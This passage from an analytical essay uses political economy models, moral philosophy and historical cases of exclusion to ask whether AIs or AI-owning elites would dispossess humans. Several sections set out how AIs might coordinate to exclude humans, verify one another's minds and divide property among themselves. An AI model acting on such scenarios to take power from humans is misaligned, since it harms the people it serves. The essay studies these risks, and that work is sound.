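| The poor revolt | 15 | 0 |
| The rich extend the vote | 17.5 | 130 |

The rich would prefer to buy peace with transfers, which would cost them less than 6 each. They could promise to pay every year, and if the poor believed them, the promise would be worth 17.5 to the poor and nobody would revolt. But there is a 90 percent chance that the poor will be unable to revolt next year, and the rich will then have no reason to pay. The poor therefore expect transfers in only one future year out of ten, which makes the promise worth 11.4, less than the 15 that a revolt is worth.

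The vote solves this problem because the poor keep it after the danger has passed. They are the majority of voters, so they set the tax in quiet years as well as dangerous ones. Extending the vote costs each rich person 30, but a revolt would cost them everything.

Poor people who can threaten revolt more often may be less likely to get the vote, because they can count on frequent transfers and will settle for them. In this example, that happens when the chance to threaten revolt comes in more than about 63 percent of years. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without extending the vote.

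Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected this part of the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on the correction. Acemoglu's lectures include a middle range, from about 15 to 63 percent in this example, where the rich sometimes extend the vote and sometimes rely on transfers and risk revolution. Osborne (2024) also disputes the history, arguing in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misread what Earl Grey, the British prime minister, said about the Reform Act of 1832.

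In the original model, the rich cannot put down a revolt. In the lectures, Acemoglu lets them do so by force, which costs everyone a fraction of that year's income. If this fraction is small enough, the rich use force and share nothing. In the example above, they would need force so rarely that they would choose it unless each use cost nearly 99 percent of a year's income. Greater inequality makes force more attractive, since poor voters would then raise taxes further. In Acemoglu's model, democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality, because the poor have too little to gain from revolt when inequality is low, and the rich prefer force when it is very high.

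Winning the vote may also change less than the poor hope. In another of Acemoglu's models, a small elite responds to democracy by spending more on unofficial influence, and in the simplest version this spending fully cancels the effect of the vote. His main example is the American South, where repression and low wages for Black workers persisted after the Civil War even though Black men had gained the vote.

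An AI-centred order would face this pressure only if its outsiders could sometimes do serious damage and stopping them was expensive. Human rulers have had to pay soldiers and police, and worry about which side they would take. A few people who commanded obedient machines would not have that worry, and neither would a society of AIs. If machines made repression cheap, then under the model the excluded humans would get neither transfers nor votes, however angry they were.

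AIs would be more dangerous as outsiders, because they would run much of what the insiders depended on. But humans would have good reason to hesitate before giving them the vote. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI, so AI voters could soon outnumber human ones. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote can't be taken back once it is given, which is why it reassures the poor. For the same reason, humans might prefer to risk repression rather than give AIs the vote.

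### Moral criticism

Competition and revolt don't require insiders to care about outsiders, but Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) describes how insiders might come to do so. Humans evolved to care about their relatives, people who return favours and their own group. But people who live together also have to justify what they do with reasons that others can accept, which means not counting their own interests for more than their neighbours'. Someone who reasons this way within a tribe will find it hard to explain why the reasoning should stop at the tribe's border. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it for their own purposes may end up further along than they intended. He thinks it leads to concern for every creature that can suffer.

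In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer treats the history of moral change as evidence that there are moral truths to discover. By liberalism he means treating people as moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence. He argues that the world has moved in this direction on many issues for centuries. Europe's annual murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. About half of all countries are now genuine democracies, up from none in 1800. Slavery, once widely accepted, is now illegal everywhere.

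Huemer rejects other explanations. Genes cannot have changed fast enough, since racial segregation was still legal in parts of the United States in the 1960s. Random cultural drift would not push so many countries the same way on so many issues. Industry might have made slavery unprofitable, but that would not explain why people also turned against torture or let women vote. Huemer concludes that people are gradually discovering that liberalism is correct, much as astronomers in different countries came to agree about how the Earth formed. He adds that liberal beliefs go against the biases we would expect evolution and culture to produce, such as favouring one's own group.

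If Huemer is right, people have gradually been persuaded that exclusionary orders are wrong, and we might expect them to reject future ones too. But he expects agreement to take centuries or even millennia, and outsiders whom the insiders want to remove may be gone by then.

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think the trend depends on conditions that could disappear. They call inclusive morality a "luxury good", meaning it is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the harsh conditions in which humans evolved. Signs of danger from outside the group, such as violence, disease or competition for resources, bring out a tendency to exclude. In safer surroundings that tendency lies dormant, and people can extend their concern to strangers.

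*Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'* (Brownstein and Kelly 2019), a review of the book, explains that people also become more hostile to outsiders when they mistakenly believe that conditions are threatening. A leader could therefore undo much of the moral progress by persuading insiders that outsiders were dangerous, even in a rich and peaceful country.

Huemer doubts that comfort makes people liberal, because past aristocrats were rich and secure and still oppressed everyone else. This is a good objection to the view that comfort is enough. It is a weaker objection to Buchanan and Powell, who treat favourable conditions as necessary for inclusive morality but not sufficient. On their account, progress could reverse, so history gives us less reason to be confident about the future than Huemer thinks.

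### Whether powerful people would agree and act

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse are even more doubtful in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They think most people with power would be unlikely to come to hold accurate moral views and act on them, even if everyone had superintelligent advisers.

Countries did not arrive independently at the progress Huemer describes. Many abolished slavery under pressure from Britain, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing a world war. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, when the US government was pressing it to, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If a few powerful countries spread their values in this way, worldwide agreement is weaker evidence that the values are true. Liberal values may also have spread because liberal societies did better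 economically. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that this advantage might not last if human labour has no economic value.

Another reason is that outsiders did much of the work of opening closed orders themselves, by arguing, striking and building movements. Some victims cannot do this, such as the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day. Developers could also design digital minds that never complained about their servitude and even enjoyed it, though this might still be wrong. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill adds that developers may train such minds to endorse their situation whatever it is really like.

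Better advice would help only people who wanted to take it. Politicians usually pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to act on it, and powerful people may use AI in the same way. They might also hear a sound moral argument and ignore it, just as someone may buy a partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after endless reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead.

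Wealth also does not reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 percent of that income.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's last reason applies whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

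Only some of this counts against inclusion. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether the future will be close to the best possible one, which would require agreement on very difficult questions, such as which experiences are most valuable. Protecting outsiders from robbery requires much less agreement. People with very different ideas of a good life already agree that slavery is wrong. The more serious worries for outsiders are that the powerful will not care and that victims will be unable to speak.

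Moral criticism can work on human insiders only if they hear it and some of them have a conscience. Huemer similarly argues that the British could have held India by force but were unwilling to, whereas Genghis Khan would have had Gandhi killed. A rich AI-centred order run by humans would at least meet Buchanan and Powell's condition of safety and abundance, unless its rulers saw the outsiders as a threat.

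If the insiders are AIs, we know less. The tendencies that Buchanan and Powell describe come from human evolution, and AIs may lack both the hostility that danger brings out and the sympathy that safety allows. Singer's argument might still apply to AIs that have to justify themselves to one another, but they could settle on reasons that apply only to AIs. If Huemer is right that reason can discover moral truths, a superintelligent AI should be very good at finding them. But some philosophers hold that a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being any less inclined to steal, and the same might be true of an AI.

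A minority of sympathetic insiders might be enough to protect humans. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between groups with different values than in general agreement. Insiders who cared about humans could pay the others to leave humans alone, just as someone who cares about caged birds can pay to have one set free. If humans needed only the Earth and the other insiders wanted distant galaxies, the price might be low. But caring about humans would also make the sympathetic insiders vulnerable to extortion, because anyone who wanted something from them could threaten to hurt humans.

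## The argument that insiders can shut out one group and still trust one another

The LessWrong commenter who answered Mijic with the example of American slavery agreed that property rights benefit almost everyone, but saw no reason why the rules should cover everyone. White Americans had both secure property and the proceeds of robbery, which in purely selfish terms may have been better for them than either lawlessness or equal rights. The commenter therefore expected strong groups to keep "gerrymandering the property schema" in their own favour.

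The commenter said that insiders need both enough force to take what they want and a marker that lets them combine against outsiders without turning on one another. Race worked as a marker in the United States because nobody could lose it. A white farmer could watch his neighbour buy and sell people without fearing that he would be sold himself, however poor he became. Poverty or disloyalty would have been a worse marker, since any insider might become poor or fall under suspicion.

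Guive Assadi argues that each AI would fear being shut out next. If the outsiders are all humans, the argument that insiders can still trust one another is a direct reply to this, because no AI can turn into a human.

The commenter also mentioned pogroms against Jews and raids by warrior peoples on farming peoples. Raids are weaker evidence, because raiders and farmers did not share a legal system from which anyone could be excluded. Slavery fits the argument better, because the same American courts enforced both a white man's contracts and his ownership of other people.

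### Hens, mice and inspectable minds

MIRI defends a similar position in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of its online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It first questions whether there would be a society of AIs. One AI might use a breakthrough to dominate the others. Several AIs might build a single successor to pursue a mixture of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid the losses from competing. MIRI calls this a hard question, but it thinks a plan for human safety is unpromising if it needs AIs to have trouble coordinating.

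In MIRI's view, even if many separate AIs need property rules, they could agree to leave each other's things alone without also agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. An AI that robbed humans would not get a reputation as a thief either, just as someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn does not conclude that the farmer will steal from other people.

The example works because everyone already agrees that the eggs belong to the farmer. If he took them from a neighbour's barn, everyone would call him a thief. Humans are in the neighbour's position, because under present law they are the registered owners of nearly everything. MIRI's example describes how AIs might see the matter once they had stopped recognising human ownership, but it doesn't explain how they would all come to stop.

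MIRI's other thought experiment deals with that change. In it, a city's laws give real mice most of the property and the power to make all the big decisions. The mice choose by running across a board with options written on it, and the human residents have to obey. MIRI predicts that the humans would end up with almost all the power, because the arrangement is so far from any equilibrium that it cannot last, although nobody could predict when it would end or what the new constitution would be.

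This is a good reason to doubt that humans could govern much more capable AIs by legal title alone, but a weaker reason to expect that humans would lose everything. The residents would soon stop taking orders from mice, but they might keep feeding them if it took very little effort. People also respect the property of some owners who cannot defend it. A child who inherits a factory usually keeps it, even though the managers are far more able. But the managers were once children, and many have children of their own, so they have a personal interest in a rule that protects children's property. AIs would have no such interest in a rule that protected humans.

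MIRI is also more confident than Assadi that AIs could verify one another's honesty. It suggests they could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trusted. Humans could not take part, because they could not design a trustworthy mind or spot a design that would cheat them.

If AIs could inspect one another's minds, they would hardly need a marker, because they could trust any mind that passed inspection. But some AIs might be no better than humans at judging the most advanced designs. The insiders would then be the AIs that could check one another's work, and the outsiders would include humans and the weaker AIs. The weaker AIs would have a reason to side with humans while they still could.

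### Who can safely throw out whom

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) tests both sides of this dispute with a formal model of a society in which no law or promise binds anyone. Each member has a fixed amount of power, such as guns, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members' power. Under majority rule, a coalition with more than half of a larger group's power can permanently throw out the rest of that group. Members want to stay in and to hold as large a share of the coalition's power as possible.

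A coalition that has thrown out its rivals cannot guarantee that its members will not turn on each other. A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the rest. A subgroup is able to if it has enough power within the coalition to prevail. It is willing to only if it is self-enforcing too, since otherwise some of its members would be thrown out next and would refuse to help.

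The definition refers to itself, so we have to start with the smallest groups. A group of one is always self-enforcing. A group of two is not, unless its members are exactly equal, because the stronger throws out the weaker. A group of three is self-enforcing if no member has more power than the other two combined. Any two could throw out the third, but the weaker of the two refuses, because the stronger could then throw them out. Assadi relies on this fear of being next, and it does prevent expulsions in such a group of three.

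A society's rulers are the self-enforcing coalition that is winning within it and has the least total power, because its members get the largest shares. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays. The first three cases in the table come from Acemoglu and colleagues. The last two are new calculations that apply the same rules to other numbers.

| Members' power | Who rules | Who is thrown out |
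|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | Nobody |
| 0.1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 0.1, 4, 5, 10 |

In the first case, the members with 4, 7 and 10 can throw out the member with 2 and stop there, because 10 is less than 4 plus 7. In the second case, the member with 10 outweighs any two of the others combined, so none of them dares to join it in a group of three. The members with 3, 4 and 5 have 12 between them, so they can safely throw out the strongest member. The most capable AI would therefore not necessarily be an insider if the others could combine against it.

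The five members in the third case stay together even though they have every reason to distrust one another. The four weaker ones have a combined strength of 22 and could throw out the member with 20. But the members with 3, 4 and 5 would then turn on the member with 10, so that member refuses to help. The member with 20 can't find allies either, because in any smaller group it would outweigh all the others combined and could throw them out. If any of the four weaker members died, the member with 20 would rule alone.

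In the fourth case, a member with 0.1 units of power joins the stable group of 3, 4 and 5. The original three hold 12 of the 12.1 units and were already safe from one another, so they throw out the newcomer and nothing else changes. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that adding weak enough members never changes who rules.

In the fifth case, the member with 0.1 replaces the one with 3 in the group of five. The four weaker members now have only 19.1 between them, so the member with 20 throws them all out. The member with 3 could not have beaten any of the others alone, but its power kept the other three weaker members safe. A member in that position needs just over 1 unit of power, about a fortieth of the group's total, to prevent the expulsion.

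Fear of being next therefore protects members whose removal would tip the balance of power, but not the powerless. If several AIs relied on human armies or human-owned chips to hold a stronger AI in check, they would have a good reason to defend human rights. But human power might become too small to matter without anyone attacking humans. In the stable group of five, for example, the strongest member could rule alone if the member with 3 gained no power while the other four more than tripled theirs. The others might prevent this by giving the weakest member more power, but they could also increase their own.

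Humans without a stake in AI would start in a worse position. If power came from owning AIs, the members of the model would be the owners, and a person who owned none would count for about as much as the member with 0.1. It is harder to say how the model applies when AIs are the outsiders. They have no legal power now, but AIs that could refuse orders or sabotage equipment would have another kind of power that rival human groups would have to take into account.

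### How far insiders could trust one another

The model also casts doubt on the idea that insiders would be safe from each other. If members have nearly equal power, the size of a ruling coalition must be one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on). In a group of ten nearly equal AIs, seven would therefore throw out the three that were slightly stronger, even if no marker set those three apart and no humans were involved.

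Making it harder to throw members out does not always protect them. In the group of 3, 4 and 5, the members with 3 and 4 together have just over 58 percent of the power. Under majority rule, the member with 3 would refuse to help throw out the member with 5, because the member with 4 would then have 57 percent of the remaining power and could throw it out next. If a coalition needs 58 percent to win, the member with 4 can no longer do this, so the two can safely join and throw out the member with 5. A rule that let AIs trust their allies more could similarly make it easier for them to exclude others.

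Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with the Politburo, the committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. Of the 40 members appointed between 1919 and 1952, 12 were still alive at the end of that period. The Politburo had ordered 17 of the 28 deaths. After two members killed themselves in the 1930s, the Politburo had 11 current or former members executed in less than a year. Some of those executed had earlier voted to execute colleagues. When Stalin died in 1953, Lavrenty Beria became the most powerful man in the country. The others overthrew him within four months, much as the members with 3, 4 and 5 would throw out the member with 10 if the one with 20 died.

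In the late 1930s, Politburo members also signed execution lists of ordinary citizens, some with thousands of names. Those citizens had no part in the balance of power at the top, and killing them did not disturb it. The model fits this contrast well, but Acemoglu and colleagues made up the power levels they assigned to Politburo members, so the Soviet case only illustrates the model and does not test it.

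Insiders have been a danger to each other in many other dictatorships. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) cite an estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, and note that many such regimes depend on a balance between groups that cannot defeat one another. American slaveholders, by contrast, had courts and elections to settle disputes among themselves. The model does not apply directly to an order whose insiders have effective law.

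It also leaves out production. Throwing out a member destroys no output and discourages no investment, yet Assadi expects this kind of loss to restrain AIs. Egorov and Sonin list the same loss among the costs that real dictators face when they expropriate businesses. If robbing a powerless group made the powerful poorer, they might leave it alone even though the group could not affect the balance.

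The model also assumes that members can't make binding agreements in advance. If they could, insiders might agree to exclude one group and never go further, which would remove the fear of being next. They might equally agree to protect everyone. Finally, the model doesn't allow anyone back in once they are out. In practice, a losing group of insiders might arm outsiders and promise them rights, so even people with little power could have some value as future allies.

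### When one group stands by

Insiders who have law still need someone to enforce it against the ruler. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can wrong one group if another lets him. Rights are secure only if respecting them is in the ruler's interest.

The following payoffs are made up to show how such a game works, and are not Weingast's. A ruler governs two groups, A and B, which each produce 10 a year. Holding office is worth 3 to the ruler, who can also take 4 from a group. A group loses 1 if it challenges him, and he falls only if both groups challenge him. The table shows what happens if he takes 4 from A, with the payoffs in the order ruler, A, B.

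| | B acquiesces | B challenges |
|---|---|---|
| **A acquiesces** | 7, 6, 10 | 7, 6, 9 |
| **A challenges** | 7, 5, 10 | 0, 9, 9 |

When the ruler robs only A, B gets 10 by acquiescing and 9 by challenging, whatever A does, so B acquiesces. A knows this and does not resist alone. The ruler gets 7, instead of the 3 he would get by robbing nobody. Robbing both groups would be riskier for him. Each group would then get 9 if both challenged him and 6 if neither did, so both would gain by removing him together, though each would challenge him only if it expected the other to.

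If the game repeats every year, several outcomes can last. The ruler may rob A every year or B every year. He may also rob nobody, if each group expects to lose the other's help forever after abandoning it once. B would then save 1 by staying out this year but lose 4 in every later year, so unless it cares very little about the future, it defends A, and a ruler who expects this leaves both groups alone.

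With two groups, only A can help B. Suppose there is also a group C, that B and C together can remove the ruler, and that A is too weak to affect the outcome. B and C could follow a rule of defending everyone or a rule of defending only each other, and either rule can last. Under the second rule, the ruler can safely rob A. If he takes 4 from A and gives 1 each to B and C, they each have 11 a year instead of the 10 they would have if he robbed nobody.

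B and C defend each other because each still fears being next, but their fear doesn't protect A. They only need to be able to tell an attack on A from an attack on one of themselves, and the commenter's marker lets them do that. If A stands for humans and B and C for two groups of AIs, the AIs could keep reliable property rights among themselves while someone robbed humans every year.

But a rule of defending everyone can also last, and B and C lose only 1 a year by following it instead of dividing A's property. AIs that developed under laws protecting everyone might each expect the others to keep defending everyone. B could safely abandon the rule only if it knew that C would not treat B's silence about A as a betrayal. Both could learn of the change at the same time through a public announcement or a law naming the people it no longer protected.

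Weingast applies his approach to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s, Charles II changed town charters to drive his opponents, the Whigs, out of power, and the Tories largely supported him. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories too. Leaders of both parties invited William of Orange to invade, and James fled. The new settlement limited the crown in ways that both Whigs and Tories were prepared to defend.

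The Tories learned that they could be next, as Assadi's argument predicts. They also had a strong reason to make peace with the Whigs, who were still powerful enough to help remove a king. Catholics were weaker. The settlement barred them from the throne, and the law kept them out of Parliament until 1829. For about 140 years, Protestant politicians had firm rules among themselves that they did not extend to Catholics.

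### Whether AIs would side with AIs

An exclusionary order of this kind can work only if everyone expects the same dividing line. The reply about Germans and Englishmen also applies to the commenter's view that AIs would naturally combine against humans. AIs might instead divide by company, country or the people they served, with humans on every side.

The coalition model partly supports this reply. A coalition of all AIs would be larger than necessary, so its members would have to share the proceeds widely. Some of them might do better in a smaller winning coalition that included humans. Members can even prefer weak allies to strong ones, because weak allies take a smaller share. In the society of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the member with 3 is an insider partly because it is no threat to the others. Humans could benefit in the same way, but only while they had enough power to be worth including.

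The line between AIs and humans has an advantage over most other dividing lines because it is easy to see and hard to cross. But an AI's maker is also fixed, so AIs from one company could use that to exclude everyone else, including other AIs.

Some experiments test whether language models already favour AIs over humans. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of texts about the same product, scientific paper or film. A person had written one text and a language model the other, with no label showing which was which. The models had to recommend one, and saw each pair in both orders because many of them tended to pick whichever came first. The table shows how often the models and human judges chose an item when GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written its description.

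| Type of item | Chosen by language models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People liked the AI-written descriptions less than the models did, which suggests that the models weren't simply choosing better writing. But only 13 people took part, and the gap disappeared for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for an AI to write for them will lose out when AIs make decisions. That would hurt humans without a stake in AI more than humans in general. A preference for AI-written text would also be a poor way to tell AIs from humans, because anyone can send a message that an AI wrote.

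The results could reflect a taste for a certain style of writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model favoured its own writing over that of other models. The extra preference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and the experiment would very probably have detected one of 5 points. Every model liked GPT-4's product descriptions, regardless of which company had made the model. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AIs describe brands, so he has a business interest in the answer, but the data are public.

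Other experiments do find a preference for familiar writing, which could divide AIs from one another as well as from humans. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, language models consistently chose résumés they had written over those by people or other models, even when the quality was similar. Żatuchin also reviews studies in which AI judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points.

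AI judges often favour texts labelled as human-written. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found a stronger bias towards this label in AI judges than in people. It compared passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau with AI-written ones. With correct labels, AI judges chose the AI-written passage 29.8 percent of the time. Swapping the labels raised this by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for human judges.

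AI judges in *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also gave higher scores to texts labelled with human names than to texts labelled with the names of AI models. They did not consistently favour their own makers. Anthropic's judge raised its scores for texts labelled as a rival company's, while Google's lowered them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI judges ranked expert authors highest, followed by humans, language models and unknown authors.

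Judging texts is very different from dividing property. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a slightly closer task, in which AI agents divided points. The experimenters split 64 agents into two groups that differed only in name. Each agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two recipients, where giving more to one meant giving less to the other. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AIs, but this favouritism disappeared when the experimenters told them that the other group was entirely human.

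The AIs discriminated against other AIs over an arbitrary label but treated humans fairly, which is nearly the reverse of what the commenter expected. Wang and colleagues think the models learned favouritism from human writing and that a separate norm about humans suppresses it. The norm seems fragile, because the favouritism could return when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found a similar concern for humans in newer models. It asked nine models to make risky choices about tokens that belonged to themselves, to a person or to another AI. Five chose differently depending on the owner, and all five were at least as careful with a person's tokens as with their own or another AI's. Claude Opus 5 gave up about a fifth of the expected winnings to reduce the risk to a person. It took more risks with its own tokens, and slightly more still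 with another AI's. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were more careful with another AI's tokens than with their own.

Some evidence points the other way. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), AIs were more easily swayed by a majority opinion when they learned that it came from other AIs, but they did not give less weight to a human majority. The difference could come from training, since developers write much more about how models should treat users than about how they should treat other AIs.

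Overall, these experiments give little reason to think that today's models regard AIs as one side and humans as the other. But the experiments involved only words, points or tokens, and no AI stood to gain anything lasting by excluding humans. The commenter's argument also does not require AIs to like one another. White Americans did not have to like each other to profit from slavery, and AIs that favoured humans when little was at stake might act differently if they could divide most of the world's property among themselves.

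## How long exclusionary orders have lasted

Weingast's approach explains how an order might protect its members and rob everyone else year after year, but not how long this could last. The table gives dates for nine exclusionary orders whose outsiders were all human. Each order is dated conservatively, from the first firm evidence of its main rule, which may be centuries after people began to follow it, until the law changed, even if the practice continued.

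| Order | Outsiders and what they lacked | Outsiders' share of the population | Cautious dates | Years | Rules among insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouchability in India | Dalits: land, trade, shared wells, courts, schools | 17–21% today | c. AD 400–1950 | 1,550 | Varied with the ruler |
| Hereditary slavery in Korea | Slaves: control of their labour, safety from sale | Over 30% from the 15th to the mid-18th century | 1039–1886 | 847 | Firmer for the elite than for commoners |
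| Coverture in England | Wives: their own money and goods, contracts | About a sixth around 1850 | c. 1188–1882 | 690 | Firm |
| Venice's closed nobility | Commoners: seats in the Great Council, high office | About 95% of the city | 1297–1797 | 500 | Firm |
| Slavery in Wallachia and Moldavia | Roma: free movement, free choice of spouse, safety from sale | About 7% in the 1850s | 1385–1856 | 471 | Weak |
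| Helotage in Sparta | Helots: land of their own, free movement, citizenship | 70–88% of Spartans and helots combined | c. 650–195 BC | 455 | Firm, but poor citizens lost their status |
| American slavery | Enslaved Black people: property, movement, legal marriage, the vote | 18% in 1790, 13% in 1860 | 1662–1865 | 203 | Firm |
| Segregation in the American South | Black Southerners: the vote, shared schools, marriage to white people | About a third in 1900 | 1890–1965 | 75 | Firm on property, weaker on voting |
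| Apartheid in South Africa | People classed as non-white: the vote, most land, free movement | 79% in 1951 | 1948–1994 | 46 | Firm |

Six of the nine orders lasted more than 400 years. The size of the excluded group does not explain the differences in how long they lasted. Roma slavery excluded a small minority and the Venetian nobility excluded nearly everybody, yet they lasted about equally long. Sparta and South Africa both excluded a large majority, but the Spartan order lasted about ten times as long.

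### Dating caste

India has an estimated 3,000 to 4,000 castes, ranked groups that people belong to by birth and usually marry within. At the bottom were the castes that others called Untouchable, whose members now often call themselves Dalits. *Caste in Stone* (Hoff and Pandey, 2026) reports that before independence they could not own land or sell in markets, and that custom kept them out of temples, courts, shared wells and most schools, though the details differed by region. Hoff and Pandey put Dalits at about 21 percent of the population today. The 2011 census counted 16.6 percent, but it left out Dalits who are Muslim or Christian.

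The *Manusmriti*, an ancient Hindu law code, restricts marriage between castes. Historians disagree about its date, and a law code is better evidence of what its writers wanted than of what people did. Some scholars have argued that strict endogamy (marriage only within one's own group) began only a few hundred years ago, under British rule. Genetic evidence can test this, because generations of marriage within a group leave traces in its members' DNA.

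Moorjani, Thangaraj and colleagues (2013) studied 73 groups from the subcontinent in *Genetic Evidence for Recent Population Mixture in India*. Most descend from two very different ancestral populations, which mixed between about 1,900 and 4,200 years ago. After that, even closely related groups rarely mixed. These dates are for the mixing, so they show only that widespread endogamy came later.

Basu, Sarkar-Roy and Majumder (2016), in *Genomic reconstruction of the history of extant populations of India*, found that endogamy (marriage within a group) rapidly replaced mixing between groups about 70 generations ago, mainly among upper castes and speakers of Indo-European languages. If a generation is 22.5 years, that was about 1,575 years ago, when the Gupta emperors ruled northern India. If it is 28 years, the change happened about 1,960 years ago. *Fine-scale population structure and demographic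 history of British Pakistanis* reports that the *biraderi*, the hereditary groups within which many Pakistanis marry, also separated from one another within the last 70 generations.

A later method dates founder events, periods when a group had only a small number of ancestors, which can happen when a small community stops marrying outsiders. The group's descendants share long stretches of DNA from the same few people, and these stretches break into shorter pieces with each generation. If two places on the genome are a distance *d* apart, the correlation between what people share at one place and at the other is proportional to e^(−2*dT*), where *T* is the number of generations since the event. At a distance of 0.01, which means about a 1 percent chance of a break between the two places each generation, the correlation is 55 percent of its starting value after 30 generations and 25 percent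 after 70. Geneticists can therefore estimate *T* from how steeply the correlation falls with distance.

*Reconstructing the history of founder events using genome-wide patterns of allele sharing* (2022) applied this method to India and dated founder events in 78 groups to between about 120 and 3,500 years ago, with most in the last 600 to 1,000 years. Most of these dates are well before British rule but well after Basu and colleagues' date. Castes may have closed at different times, and a group that went through several founder events gets a date somewhere between them. The method also cannot date the start of a founder event in a group that has stayed small ever since. The results therefore count against the idea that the British created endogamy, but they do not show when caste began.

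Endogamy had large genetic effects, whatever its exact age. Kerdoncuff, Skov and colleagues (2024), in *50,000 years of Evolutionary History of India*, sequenced 2,762 genomes and looked for stretches of DNA inherited in identical form from both parents. These stretches were about five times as long in total as in Europeans or East Asians. More than 90 percent of the total came from short stretches, which point to distant shared ancestors rather than recent marriages between cousins.

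Endogamy can occur without exclusion, however. The founder-event method also picks out Ashkenazi Jews and many islanders, who married among themselves without ruling over anyone. Faxian, a Chinese monk who travelled in India in the early fifth century, gives more direct evidence of exclusion. He wrote that people known as Chandalas lived apart and struck a piece of wood when they entered a town, so that others could avoid touching them. India's constitution abolished untouchability in 1950, about 1,550 years later. Faxian saw only part of India, and the practice may have been much older there and much younger elsewhere.

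### Korea and Sparta

Records mention slaves on the Korean peninsula as early as the second century. The Korea Times (2022) cites the historian Mark Peterson's claim that Korea had the world's longest unbroken chain of slaveholding, at nearly 1,500 years. Slavery may have been fairly minor for much of that time. In the few villages with surviving documents from the seventh to ninth centuries, slaves were about 5 percent of the population. The table instead starts with a 1039 law that gave a slave's child to the mother's owner.

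Slavery later became central to Korea's economy. Young-hoon Rhee and Donghyu Yang estimate that in 1467 the country had 3.5 million slaves in a population of 9 million. Slaves made up more than 30 percent of the population until the mid-eighteenth century, and then their numbers declined. In the Taegu area, their share fell from 45 percent in 1690 to 17 percent in the 1780s. The government freed about 66,000 of its own slaves in 1801, ended hereditary slavery in 1886 and abolished all remaining slavery in 1894.

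Korean slaves looked like their owners, and a free person could become a slave. In the fourteenth century powerful families forced many commoners into slavery, and in 1413 the courts had 13,000 unresolved cases about who was a slave and who owned whom. Hereditary slavery lasted another 473 years, until 1886, even though commoners had good reason to fear being enslaved. Assadi's argument would lead us to expect them to resist slavery, but they had less power to change the law than the *yangban*, the elite who held most offices and many of the slaves and were in much less danger of enslavement.

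The helots were unfree people who farmed the land of Spartan citizens in two regions of southern Greece, Laconia and Messenia. Nobody knows when the system began. Livius, a website on ancient history, mentions a theory that it started when Dorian Greeks conquered Laconia, but suggests it may be older. The Spartan poet Tyrtaeus, writing in the seventh century BC, described conquered Messenians handing over half their crops, so the system was in place by then.

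Ancient writers left no reliable count of the helots. Scheidel, in *Helot Numbers*, estimates how many the land could have fed in the early fifth century BC. In his most generous case, Spartans own 145,000 hectares, leave half fallow each year and harvest 900 kilograms of barley per hectare from the rest. After seed and spoilage, 48.9 million kilograms remain. About 30,000 Spartans, including families, consume 6.7 million. A helot on a poor diet eats 193 kilograms a year, so the remainder feeds about 219,000 helots. With less land, poorer harvests and higher consumption by both groups, the estimate falls to 69,000. Scheidel thinks his estimates are probably maxima, partly because Spartans may have traded some grain to the *perioeci*, free people without Spartan citizenship. Even 69,000 helots would outnumber Spartans and their families by more than two to one.

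Sparta lost Messenia, and with it most of its helots, after its defeat at Leuctra in 371 BC, but helotage survived in Laconia. In *Agreste genus*, Kennell finds helots in accounts of events in 272, 222 and 195 BC, and cites the geographer Strabo's statement that the system lasted almost until Roman rule.

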